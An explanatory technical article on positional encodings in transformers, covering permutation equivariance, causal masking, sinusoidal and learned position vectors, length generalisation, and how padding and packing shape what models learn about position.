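# Positional encodings in transformers and the position-dependent patterns that models learn from data

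## Why a transformer must be told the order of its input

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items, most often pieces of text, into predictions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and most large language models now use some version of it. Earlier recurrent networks read text one word at a time, so word order was built into the procedure. A transformer processes its whole input at once, and its central operation, attention, is a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms. The first transformer therefore had a positional encoding, the term for any mechanism that gives the network information about word positions.

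A positional encoding also allows training to tie a network's predictions to position. The trained model then reproduces position-dependent patterns from its training data, even though nobody explicitly programmed it to do so.

### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Real vocabularies have roughly 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Raschka, 2026, *Understanding Positional Embeddings in Modern LLMs*). A token's position is its index in the input, counted from 0. The context window is the longest stretch of tokens the model can process at once.

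The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector learned during training for that vocabulary entry. In the original transformer this vector has 512 components. The lookup depends only on the token's identity, so in Raschka's example sentence, "The red fox jumps over the gray fox", the word "fox" gets the same vector at positions 2 and 7 (counting from 0).

A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which treats the vector at each position separately and in the same way. To write attention down, let the embeddings be the rows of a matrix $X$. Three learned matrices turn $X$ into queries $Q = XW^Q$, keys $K = XW^K$ and values $V = XW^V$. The score between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$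 is the length of a key. The softmax function exponentiates every score in a row and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive weights that sum to 1. The output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ to the extent that the weight between them is large. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original design), but one head is enough for the argument below.

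After the last layer, another learned matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of tokens $x_0, \dots, x_T$ is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_t).$$

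If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this over the whole training set.

### The same words in another order

Take the sentence "dog bites man" and a toy attention step with no positional signal. Let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "bites" and (1, 1) for "man", use each embedding as query, key and value at once, and drop the scaling factor. The scores of "dog" against the three words are 1, 0 and 1. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the weighted average is (0.84, 0.58). In "man bites dog" the same word has the same three scores in a different order, and the average does not change. The full set of outputs is:

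| Sentence | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | dog (0.84, 0.58) | bites (0.58, 0.84) | man (0.79, 0.79) |
| man bites dog | man (0.79, 0.79) | bites (0.58, 0.84) | dog (0.84, 0.58) |

Each word keeps the same output when it moves to a new position. The vector for "bites" is identical in the two sentences, so no later step that works from these vectors alone can recover who bit whom. In the sentence about the foxes, swapping the two "fox" tokens leaves the input unchanged, so both must receive the same output, and the network cannot connect "red" with one fox and "gray" with the other.

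This property is permutation equivariance: reordering the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else. The proof takes a few lines, here in the matrix form of *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026). Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ holds the rows of $X$ in a new order. The queries, keys and values of the reordered input are $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, because the learned matrices act on each row separately. If $S = QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ is the original table of scores, the new one is

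$$\frac{(PQ)(PK)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} = PSP^\top,$$

which is the old table with its rows and columns shuffled alike. Softmax works within a row, and shuffling the entries of a row does not alter the total by which it divides. The new weights are therefore $PAP^\top$, where $A = \mathrm{softmax}(S)$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(PX) = PAP^\top PV = PAV = P\,\mathrm{Attention}(X).$$

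The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so reordering its inputs also only reorders its outputs in the same way. The same is true of every further layer, so stacking more layers does not make the model sensitive to input order.

Many papers call this property permutation invariance, which strictly means that the output does not change at all when the input is reordered. That term is fine for the output at one fixed token when only the other tokens are reordered, or for a model that averages all its outputs into a single result. For the whole sequence of outputs, the accurate term is equivariance.

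### What the causal mask changes

The proof assumes that every token can attend to every other. This holds for encoders, the transformers that read a complete text to classify or represent it. Most chatbots and text generators are decoders, which produce text from left to right and apply a causal mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask replaces the score between $i$ and $j$ with minus infinity whenever $j > i$, and softmax turns that into a weight of zero.

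The proof fails for masked attention because the mask depends on position, not content. The mask can be written as a fixed matrix $M$ added to the scores, with 0 in the permitted cells and minus infinity in the rest. Reordering the input changes the scores to $PSP^\top$ but leaves $M$ unchanged. The proof would need $PMP^\top = M$, which is true only if $P$ moves nothing. With the mask, "dog" at position 0 in the toy example can attend only to itself, and its output is (1, 0). At position 2 it attends to all three words, and its output is (0.84, 0.58), as before. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) established that decoder attention lacks the symmetry, and *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved that the mask produces position-dependent attention scores even in a network with no learned parameters.

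Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains how a second layer lets a masked transformer distinguish token orders without positional encodings, using the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In one masked layer, the last token attends to the same three tokens in both cases, so its output is the same. Because the model predicts the next token from this last position, its prediction is also the same. With a second layer, the last token's output can differ. The first layer gives a and b different outputs in the two orders, since whichever comes first can attend only to itself, so the last token in the second layer averages over different vectors. In the toy example, the first masked layer gives "man" the output (0.79, 0.79) in both "dog bites man" and "bites dog man", while a second layer of the same kind gives (0.70, 0.55) for one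 order and (0.55, 0.70) for the other.

The common claim that every transformer needs an explicit positional encoding is therefore too strong. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, states as a theorem that any transformer without a positional signal is permutation-equivariant and cannot solve a task that depends on word order. The proof assumes that attention scores depend only on token content, but causally masked scores also depend on position. The theorem therefore holds for decoders only if the causal mask counts as a positional signal. An encoder has no causal mask, so it loses the order of its input without a positional encoding.

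### Regularities of place

A position-dependent regularity is a statistical pattern in which what appears depends on where it appears. Cirrincione supplies notation for the simplest kind. Let $\mu_i(v)$ be the probability that token $v$ stands at position $i$ in a text drawn at random from the collection. The collection has a position-dependent regularity if $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ differ for some pair of positions. English text has one, since a capitalised word is far more likely at position 0 than at position 1. How much such patterns help prediction has to be measured, and in many texts the neighbouring words already give most of the same information.

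News reporters, for example, put the key facts first (who did what, where and when) and the background further down. A reader who knew only that a sentence was the first in its article could guess a good deal about its contents.

Source code often opens with a licence or copyright notice. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, found such notices at the head of more than 15% of the code files they had collected for training a code model, and removed them as repetitive and irrelevant to coding. An early trial of the code-completion tool Copilot suggests what may happen when they stay in. GitHub (2021), in *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, searched 453,780 suggestions for long passages copied from the training data and found 41 clear recitations. In one of them, Copilot proposed to begin an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had occurred more than 700,000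 times in its training data. This could reflect either a learned rule about position 0 or the lack of other context in an empty file, and GitHub attributed the recitations to a lack of context.

The third example is text wrapped at a fixed width, as in old emails and court rulings, where a line break comes when the next word would run past the margin. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. One of their test lines, in a text with a limit of 50 characters, ends after 42 characters with the words "also called". The word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct prediction is a line break. When they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability at every width by the third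 line. They also found an internal count of the characters since the last line break. Overwriting that count with the value for another place in the line changed the model's prediction of a line break to match, which is good evidence that the model uses the count.

No positional encoding supplies that number, because encodings represent token indices, while the margin is measured in characters and tokens differ in length. The model has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, which it learned to do from next-token training.

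These models learn patterns involving margins and licences from data, without hand-written rules. Cross-entropy falls whenever the model gives the true next token a higher probability, and any feature of the input that helps it do so, including position, can lower the loss. Suppose that a certain token opens 15% of the files in a collection, that each file is 1,000 tokens long, and that elsewhere the token appears once in 10,000 places. Its overall frequency is then about 0.00025. A model that predicts from overall frequency has a loss of 8.3 each time the token opens a file. A model that can recognise the start of a file gives the token a probability of 0.15 there, which reduces the loss to 1.9. With a difference that large, gradient descent will train the network to use position if it has any way to detect it. Learning a pattern lowers the loss in the same way whether the pattern is a convention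 that helps readers or just boilerplate.

### Position in what?

A positional encoding represents a token's index in the context window, not its place in a document, such as "the start of a file" in the example just given. The two often differ in training because developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into windows of equal length. A source file may then begin at index 700, with the first token of its licence directly after an unrelated article, and another window may begin halfway through a novel. As a result, a pattern that is strong at the start of documents can be only weakly present at index 0, and the model has to recognise the beginning of a document by other means, such as the special token that developers often insert between documents.

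In a chatbot conversation, a token can also have a position in the reply, counted from the first token the model produces. Suppose a conversation has reached 400 tokens, and the model answers with a 20-token introduction followed by a complete source file. The first token of that file is at position 0 in the document, 20 in the reply and 420 in the context window. A model that habitually opens its answers with a compliment does so at the start of the reply, which might be window index 50 after a short question and 5,000 after a long one. Placing 500 unrelated tokens before a document shifts all of its window indices by 500 but doesn't change positions within the document. A report that a model treats "the beginning" differently could refer to the beginning of the document, the reply or the context window, so it helps to know which one was varied.

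## Computing sinusoidal position vectors

The first transformer marked token order with position vectors. A position vector is a list of numbers that depends only on a token's index in the context window. The model adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer, so the two "fox" tokens in the earlier example sentence enter the network as different vectors. Vaswani and colleagues computed the position vectors from sines and cosines instead of learning them.

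### The formula

Let $t$ be the position and $d$ the number of components in an embedding (512 in the original model). The formula fills the position vector two components at a time. The pairs have numbers $i = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1$, and pair $i$ is

$$\mathrm{PE}(t)_{2i} = \sin(\omega_i t), \qquad \mathrm{PE}(t)_{2i+1} = \cos(\omega_i t), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1}{10000^{2i/d}}.$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the frequency of pair $i$, the angle in radians by which the pair advances from one token to the next. The frequencies form a geometric sequence that starts at 1 for pair 0 and has ratio $10000^{-2/d}$, which is about 0.965 when $d$ is 512. At that size there are 256 pairs, with 64 for every tenfold drop in frequency.

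Each pair repeats every $2\pi/\omega_i$ positions, which is its wavelength. The shortest wavelength is $2\pi$, about 6.3 tokens. Vaswani and colleagues give the longest as $10000 \cdot 2\pi$, about 62,800 tokens, but the last pair's wavelength is actually slightly shorter, about 60,600 tokens.

The number 10,000 has no derivation. *Improving Transformers using Faithful Positional Encoding* (2024) describes it as hard-coded, possibly the best of a few values the designers tried, and suggests that the aim was to capture relations between words at different length scales. A larger number would lengthen the wavelengths of the slower pairs and leave pair 0 unchanged.

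### An example with four components

With $d = 4$ there are two pairs, with frequencies 1 and $10000^{-2/4} = 0.01$. At position 3 their angles are 3 and 0.03 radians, and the position vector is

$$(\sin 3,\ \cos 3,\ \sin 0.03,\ \cos 0.03) \approx (0.141,\ -0.990,\ 0.030,\ 1.000).$$

The same calculation gives the vectors for other positions:

| Position | $\sin t$ | $\cos t$ | $\sin 0.01t$ | $\cos 0.01t$ |
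|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.540 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.909 | −0.416 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −0.990 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| 6 | −0.279 | 0.960 | 0.060 | 0.998 |
| 44 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.426 | 0.905 |

The fast pair (the first two columns of numbers) changes a lot between neighbouring positions, so a model can use it to tell position 0 from position 1. But it repeats every 6.28 tokens, so at position 44, almost exactly seven wavelengths from the start, it is nearly back to its value at position 0. The slow pair hardly differs between positions 0 and 1, but it differs clearly between positions 0 and 44. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, compares the pairs to clocks that run at different speeds. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares them to the digits of a binary number, in which lower digits flip more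 often than higher ones.

The frequencies a model needs depend on the pattern in its data. To predict a licence notice only at position 0, it needs the high-frequency pairs, because the low-frequency pairs have almost the same values at positions 0 and 5. The low-frequency pairs are enough to model a gradual drift from the start of a text to its end. Sinusoids generally suit data that varies smoothly.

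### Moving along the text is a rotation

Take one pair with frequency $\omega$ and move it $k$ places, from position $t$ to position $t + k$. The formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum give

$$\sin(\omega t + \omega k) = \cos(\omega k)\sin(\omega t) + \sin(\omega k)\cos(\omega t),$$
$$\cos(\omega t + \omega k) = -\sin(\omega k)\sin(\omega t) + \cos(\omega k)\cos(\omega t),$$

or, as a matrix,

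$$\begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega(t+k) \\ \cos \omega(t+k) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega k & \sin \omega k \\ -\sin \omega k & \cos \omega k \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega t \\ \cos \omega t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is a rotation through the angle $\omega k$. It contains $k$ but not $t$, so the same rotation takes position 3 to position 4 and position 803 to position 804. In the example, a step of one place turns the fast pair by 1 radian. Applying the matrix to $(0.141, -0.990)$ gives a new sine of $0.540 \times 0.141 - 0.841 \times 0.990 = -0.757$, which is $\sin 4$. Each pair in the whole vector turns through its own angle.

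The proof needs both the sine and the cosine, because the sine at one position does not determine the sine at the next. At frequency 1, the sine is almost the same at positions 3 and 19 (0.141 and 0.150), but it is −0.757 at position 4 and 0.913 at position 20. The cosines at positions 3 and 19 differ clearly, at −0.990 and 0.989.

Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids partly because they hypothesised that this property would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative position, for instance to the token three places back. Rotary encoding, which Raschka gives as an example of typical practice in 2026, applies rotations of this kind directly to the queries and keys.

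### How similar two positions are

The dot product of two position vectors measures how alike they are. For positions $m$ and $n$, each pair contributes $\sin\omega_i m \sin\omega_i n + \cos\omega_i m \cos\omega_i n$, which is the formula for the cosine of a difference. Adding up the pairs gives

$$\mathrm{PE}(m) \cdot \mathrm{PE}(n) = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} \cos\big(\omega_i (m - n)\big).$$

The dot product of two position vectors depends only on the distance between their positions, even though each vector encodes an absolute index. A vector's dot product with itself is $d/2$, because the distance is zero and every cosine is therefore 1.

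In the four-component example, neighbours score $\cos 1 + \cos 0.01 \approx 1.540$, whatever their place in the text. The scores for longer distances are:

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2.000 | 1.540 | 0.584 | 0.010 | 0.346 | 1.282 | 1.958 | 1.751 |

A token's position vector is therefore much more similar to that of a token six places away than to that of an adjacent token. Similarity does not fall steadily with distance because it is a sum of waves, and the fast wave has almost completed a cycle after six tokens.

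With more pairs, the waves partly cancel and the curve is smoother, though it still has ripples. For example, with 64 components, the similarity rises from 0.734 to 0.736 of its peak between distances 5 and 6. Among whole-number distances, only 0 reaches the peak, because a cosine with frequency 1 equals 1 only at multiples of $2\pi$, and 0 is the only whole number that is such a multiple. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, also checked by computer that the highest value at any distance of 4 or more was about 0.67 to 0.79 of the peak.

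### Why adding the vector does not erase the word

Two different combinations of word and position could give the same sum, just as 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both equal 5. This happens only if the difference between the two word embeddings exactly equals the difference between two position vectors, which is very unlikely with 512 components. Training also adjusts the embeddings while the position vectors stay fixed, so gradient descent can separate any two combinations that the model fails to distinguish.

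Later layers can separate the two parts because a matrix acts on each term of a sum. If $e$ is the embedding and $W$ a learned matrix, then $(e + \mathrm{PE}(t))W = eW + \mathrm{PE}(t)W$. When word information and position information lie mostly in different directions, $W$ can keep one and cancel the other. The slow pairs leave much room for this separation. Over the first 100 positions, the sine in each of the 64 slowest pairs stays below 0.1 and the cosine above 0.99. The positional part is therefore almost constant in a quarter of the vector, so differences between tokens there come almost entirely from the words.

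The size of the position vectors relative to the embeddings also matters. Each sine-cosine pair satisfies $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$, so every position vector of 512 components has length $\sqrt{256} = 16$. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the embeddings by $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ before adding the position vectors. They gave no reason, but without the factor an embedding of length 1 would be only one-sixteenth as long as its position vector.

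After the addition, every attention score has four parts. Write $M$ for the product $W^Q (W^K)^\top$ of the query and key matrices, and leave out the scaling factor. The score between positions $m$ and $n$ is then

$$e_m^\top M e_n + e_m^\top M\,\mathrm{PE}(n) + \mathrm{PE}(m)^\top M e_n + \mathrm{PE}(m)^\top M\,\mathrm{PE}(n).$$

The first term compares words, the last compares positions, and the two mixed terms let a word's score depend on a position. For example, a head can give extra weight to a certain word when the query is at the start of the text.

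The last term also shows how a head could attend to the token $k$ places back. Li points out that the original transformer does not use the plain dot product of position vectors as its attention score, so training has to produce weights that exploit it. If $M$ is the transpose of the rotation that moves a position vector back $k$ places, the last term becomes $\mathrm{PE}(m-k) \cdot \mathrm{PE}(n)$, which is largest when $n = m - k$. The same matrix works for every $m$ because the rotation depends only on $k$. A head in the 2017 model has keys of only 64 components, so it can do this with at most 32 of the 256 pairs.

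### Beyond the training length

In the 2017 translation tests, learned position vectors did almost exactly as well as sinusoids. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because they "may allow the model to extrapolate" to sequences longer than any in training. They had reason to hope for this, because the formula gives a vector for position 5,000 as easily as for position 5.

However, the formula only supplies the input. Gradient descent fits the matrices that process the position vectors, using the positions in the training texts. If those texts are 512 tokens long and the vectors have 512 components, 133 of the 256 pairs have a wavelength longer than the texts, so they never complete a cycle during training. Past position 512, these pairs take values that the network has never received.

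A model can fail on longer texts even when the values are familiar, because many different settings of the weights work equally well on short texts. For example, a head trained on texts of six tokens to attend to the previous token could use only the fast pair of the example, with the score $\cos(\text{distance} - 1)$. For distances 0 to 5 the scores are 0.540, 1, 0.540, −0.416, −0.990 and −0.654, so the previous token scores much higher than the others. In a text of 50 tokens, however, the token at distance 45 scores 0.9998, almost the same as the previous token. The slow pair would have separated the two, but the head didn't have to use it to do well on the short texts.

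Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, made the argument precise for a head that uses only positions. They proved that for any fixed distance, weights that produce the sum of cosines shifted to peak at that distance pick out the right token at every text length. When they trained such a head on short texts with a standard procedure, it did not learn those weights. Sinusoidal vectors can therefore represent a rule that extrapolates, but training does not necessarily find it. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction between a solution that exists and the one that gradient descent selects.

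Even a head that has learned the right rule gives the right token less weight in longer texts, because softmax divides attention among more tokens. Singh and colleagues derived this effect for rotary encoding, but the arithmetic is the same for any scores. If the right token scores 5 more than every other token, it receives a weight of 0.89 in a text of 20 tokens and 0.13 in a text of 1,000.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) ran the main test on real language in *Train Short, Test Long*. They trained a 16-layer sinusoidal model on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia text and then tested it on longer stretches. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

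| Tokens in the test input | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 |
| 562 | 19.91 |
| 612 | 20.59 |
| 712 | 24.86 |
| 1,012 | 43.54 |
| 2,512 | 132.41 |
| 15,512 | 406.01 |

The model improved slightly with the first few dozen extra tokens, then quickly got worse. These averages understate the decline because they include the first 512 tokens of each stretch, and the causal mask prevents later text from changing the predictions for those tokens. At 1,012 tokens, an overall perplexity of 43.54 implies roughly 96 for the last 500 tokens.

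Neither a larger model nor longer training texts solved the problem. The perplexity of a sinusoidal model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 512 tokens, rose from 9.71 at that length to 37.05 at 1,024 tokens and 105.42 at 2,048. When Press and colleagues trained the smaller model on 3,072 tokens, its perplexity still rose from 18.67 to 28.59 when the text was 1,000 tokens longer. They could rule out the rest of the network as the cause because the same architecture with ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, had a perplexity of 18.31 at 15,512 tokens. For language modelling, the training length is therefore close to a hard limit for sinusoidal vectors.

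Results from small models on artificial tasks are more mixed. Han and colleagues trained one-layer, one-head transformers with a vocabulary of 12 tokens on sequences of up to 20 tokens, then scored them on positions 20 to 59 of longer sequences. The sinusoidal models had an accuracy of 0.22 when the answer was the token three places back, where guessing would give about 0.08. They reached 0.87 when the answer was the first token of the sequence. This is probably because the first token has the same position vector at every length, while the token three places back almost always has a position vector that did not occur in training. With a second layer and three more heads per layer, accuracy on the three-places-back task fell to 0.11.

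Sinusoidal models can also do well on long inputs when the task does not depend on order. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports results for a majority vote, in which the model must identify the more frequent of two symbols. On inputs outside the training range, sinusoidal models averaged 95.3% when trained on sequences of at most 11 tokens and 93.8% when trained on at most 21. Models without positional encoding scored 91.6% and 95.1%, so the position vectors did no clear harm.

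Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared nine encodings on a wider range of tasks, training on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing on inputs of size up to 256. Different tasks needed different encodings. A test of extrapolation on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, especially if only one of them requires the model to locate tokens by position.

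## Training a table of position vectors

A transformer can learn its position vectors during training instead of computing them from a formula. It stores them in a table with one row per position, and gradient descent adjusts the rows along with all the other weights. A month before the first transformer appeared, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) used such a table in a translation network that combines neighbouring words by convolution. BERT, Google's 2018 encoder, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 decoder, also use one.

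### A table with a last row

Write $e(x_t)$ for the embedding of the token at position $t$ and $p_t$ for row $t$ of the table. The first layer receives

$$z_t = e(x_t) + p_t,$$

the same sum as with sinusoids. Gehring and colleagues gave each row 512 components and drew their starting values at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Before training, such rows differ from one another but carry no information about order. Row 4 is no more like row 5 than like row 400.

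A table for $n$ positions with $d$ components each has $n \times d$ parameters. The smaller version of BERT has 512 × 768 = 393,216 and the smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 × 768 = 786,432, in each case under 1% of the model's total. But the table grows with the context window. A table for 128,000 positions with 4,096 components each would have 524 million parameters, about four times as many as the entire smallest GPT-2.

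The table also sets a hard limit on input length. BERT's table has 512 rows, numbered 0 to 511, so the model has no vector for a 513th token unless someone adds a row. *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021) notes that designers must fix the maximum length before training, but considers this acceptable for many tasks because most applications already cap input length.

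### Each row learns only from its own position

Row $j$ enters the calculation only where a token stands at position $j$. If text $b$ in a training batch has $n_b$ tokens, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j} = \sum_{b\,:\,n_b > j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{b,j}},$$

where $z_{b,j}$ is the input vector at position $j$ of text $b$. Errors in predicting other tokens also contribute, since those tokens can attend to token $j$, but their influence passes through $z_{b,j}$ too. A text with 100 tokens therefore has no effect on row 100 or any later row.

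Suppose that 60% of the texts have 100 tokens, 30% have 300 and 10% have 500. Row 50 then gets gradients from every text, row 200 from 40% of them and row 400 from 10%, while row 505 gets none. Rare words have the same problem in the embedding table, but late positions are rare because of the lengths of the texts and the way the developers arranged them, not because of the language.

Singh and colleagues worked out that a row no training text reaches keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay, which makes every weight slightly smaller at each step. In both cases the row contains nothing about the task. They trained a single attention head to copy the token one place before the last, on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With a learned table, its accuracy was 1.00 at those lengths and about 0.07 on longer sequences, where guessing would give 0.05. The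 head kept attending to some fixed position inside the training range. A head with rotary encoding still scored 0.83 at 48 tokens.

Changing the strength of the weight decay did not help the learned table. Three repairs after training did not help either: stretching the table by interpolation, reusing its last row for all later positions, and rescaling the indices. In a two-layer model that had to copy at every position, accuracy fell to 0.37 on sequences of 48 tokens. One third of those tokens were at trained positions, which is close to the measured accuracy, so the model still worked at those positions and failed elsewhere.

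### How document length, padding and packing affect the rows

Training hardware processes texts in blocks of equal length. The simplest way to fill a block is to put one document in it and add padding tokens at the end. The training code masks these tokens, so they produce no gradient, and only long documents train the late rows of the table.

Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, counted the updates to each row while they fine-tuned BERT to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Row 0 changed at every step, but row 511 changed at only 62.58% of steps. The share of individual texts that reached row 511 was probably much lower, since one long text in a batch is enough to update it. The model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct words from 0 to 100, was 65.36 for answers that began in the first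 quarter of the positions and 57.03 for those that began in the last quarter. However, late answers occur only in longer texts, which may be harder for other reasons.

Their second experiment gives better evidence of a causal link. During fine-tuning, they moved a random number of padding tokens from the end of the input to near the front, which pushed the question and passage towards the later rows without changing the order of the words or the training examples. They tested the models on passages of 100 to 800 words. For models trained on 100-word passages, F1 rose by 1.07 for BERT, and by 1.45 and 1.37 for two related encoders, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. With 400-word training passages, BERT and RoBERTa gained only about 0.4, and ELECTRA lost 0.1. If undertrained rows cause some of the errors, the gains should shrink as training passages get longer, as they did here. But the gains are much smaller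 than the eight-point gap between early and late answers, so other causes probably account for most of that gap.

BERT's original training also favoured the early rows. *BERT* (2018) reports that 90% of the million training steps used texts of 128 tokens to save computation, and the rest used texts of 512 tokens to train the later position vectors. Training of rows 128 to 511 therefore started from scratch in the final stage, a weakness that *On the Transformer Growth for Progressive BERT Training* (2020) points out. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell steadily towards zero over the run. The learning rates of the last 100,000 steps add up to only about 1% of the total under the published schedule.

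Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, plotted the similarity between the rows of BERT's position table and found a visible break at position 128. They think BERT's two training stages caused the break, and its absence from the table of a simplified RoBERTa that they trained themselves supports this view.

Staged lengths are still in use. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes training in stages of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, with one document or chunk per row of the batch, followed by padding. Legal texts, full papers, PDFs and books dominate the longest stage because few other sources have documents that long. A learned table trained this way would have its rows above 2,047 fitted almost entirely to those genres. Those rows could therefore encode traits of legal and academic prose as well as a token's late position.

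Packing joins documents end to end before cutting them into blocks. This avoids most padding, so every row of the table gets about the same number of updates. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes the plain version for a small Romanian language model trained on fables, with blocks of 2,048 tokens. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that restarts any document interrupted by the previous cut, so every block begins with the start of a document. The drawback is that the openings of long documents appear more often and weigh more in training.

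A third method resets the index to 0 at each document boundary inside a block. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) adapted BERT this way, so that two texts of two and three tokens get the indices 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice in blocks of 16,000 tokens. Resetting restores the imbalance between rows, because each document uses only as many indices as it has tokens.

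| How texts fill a block | Rows with few updates | What usually stands at index 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One document, then padding | Late rows | Start of a document |
| Documents joined and cut | None | Any point in a document |
| Same, with interrupted documents restarted | None | Start of a document |
| Documents joined, index reset at each boundary | Late rows | Start of a document |

In every case, a later piece of a document too long for one block may start at index 0. The last column matters for position-dependent patterns. If licence notices open the files in a collection, plain packing spreads them over all the rows of the position table, while padding each document separately or resetting the index at each boundary concentrates them in the first few rows. Restarting interrupted documents puts one opening at index 0 of every block, but later documents in the same block still begin at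 arbitrary indices. Models with learned tables can also come to depend on the usual starting index. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) found noticeably worse performance on sentences that started at a position other than 0.

### Learned and sinusoidal vectors on the same task

Vaswani and colleagues replaced the sinusoids in their base model with a learned table and left everything else unchanged. They compared the two models on an English-to-German development set using perplexity and BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

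| Position vectors | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| Learned | 4.92 | 25.7 |

A difference of 0.1 BLEU is negligible here. Reducing the model from eight attention heads to one cost 0.9.

The table rows used in the test had plenty of training data. The dataset had 4.5 million sentence pairs, and each of the 100,000 training steps processed about 25,000 tokens of English, mostly spread over the few dozen positions that a sentence fills. The comparison shows that a well-trained table can match the formula within the usual range of lengths. It doesn't test small datasets, rarely filled rows or longer texts.

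Wang and Chen used a much smaller translation dataset, with 29,000 sentence pairs and sentences averaging 12 tokens. A model whose tables started from random values scored 32.19 BLEU. Starting from BERT's trained table raised the score to 35.94, and starting from GPT-2's raised it to 35.80. The gain was larger on unusually long sentences, from 18.04 to 23.60 with BERT's table and 25.12 with GPT-2's, perhaps because the small dataset left the later rows undertrained. The scale of the random starting values may also have contributed.

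Most of the benefit came from the encoder. BERT's table raised the score to 35.54 when only the encoder used it, but left the score at 32.08 when only the decoder did. The decoder's causal mask already supplies some information about order, which may be why the table helped it less.

### The shape of a trained table

In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia examined the 1,024 rows of GPT-2's table. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the smallest GPT-2, whose rows each have 768 components, three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation. Plotted along those three directions, the rows form a helix, with the first positions at one end and the last at the other.

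An ideal helix turns at a constant rate $\omega$ on a circle of radius $r$ while it advances by $v$ per position. In suitable coordinates, row $t$ is then

$$p_t = (r\cos\omega t,\ r\sin\omega t,\ vt),$$

and the squared distance between rows $m$ and $n$ is

$$\lVert p_m - p_n \rVert^2 = 4r^2\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\omega(m-n)}{2}\right) + v^2(m-n)^2.$$

On the right-hand side, $m$ and $n$ appear only as the difference $m - n$. The same rotation and shift take any row to the next, much as a rotation alone does for sinusoidal vectors. Training, which started from random rows, thus produced a geometry close to the one Vaswani and colleagues chose by hand. A commenter on the post suggested that this shape helps the model look back a fixed number of tokens from anywhere in the text.

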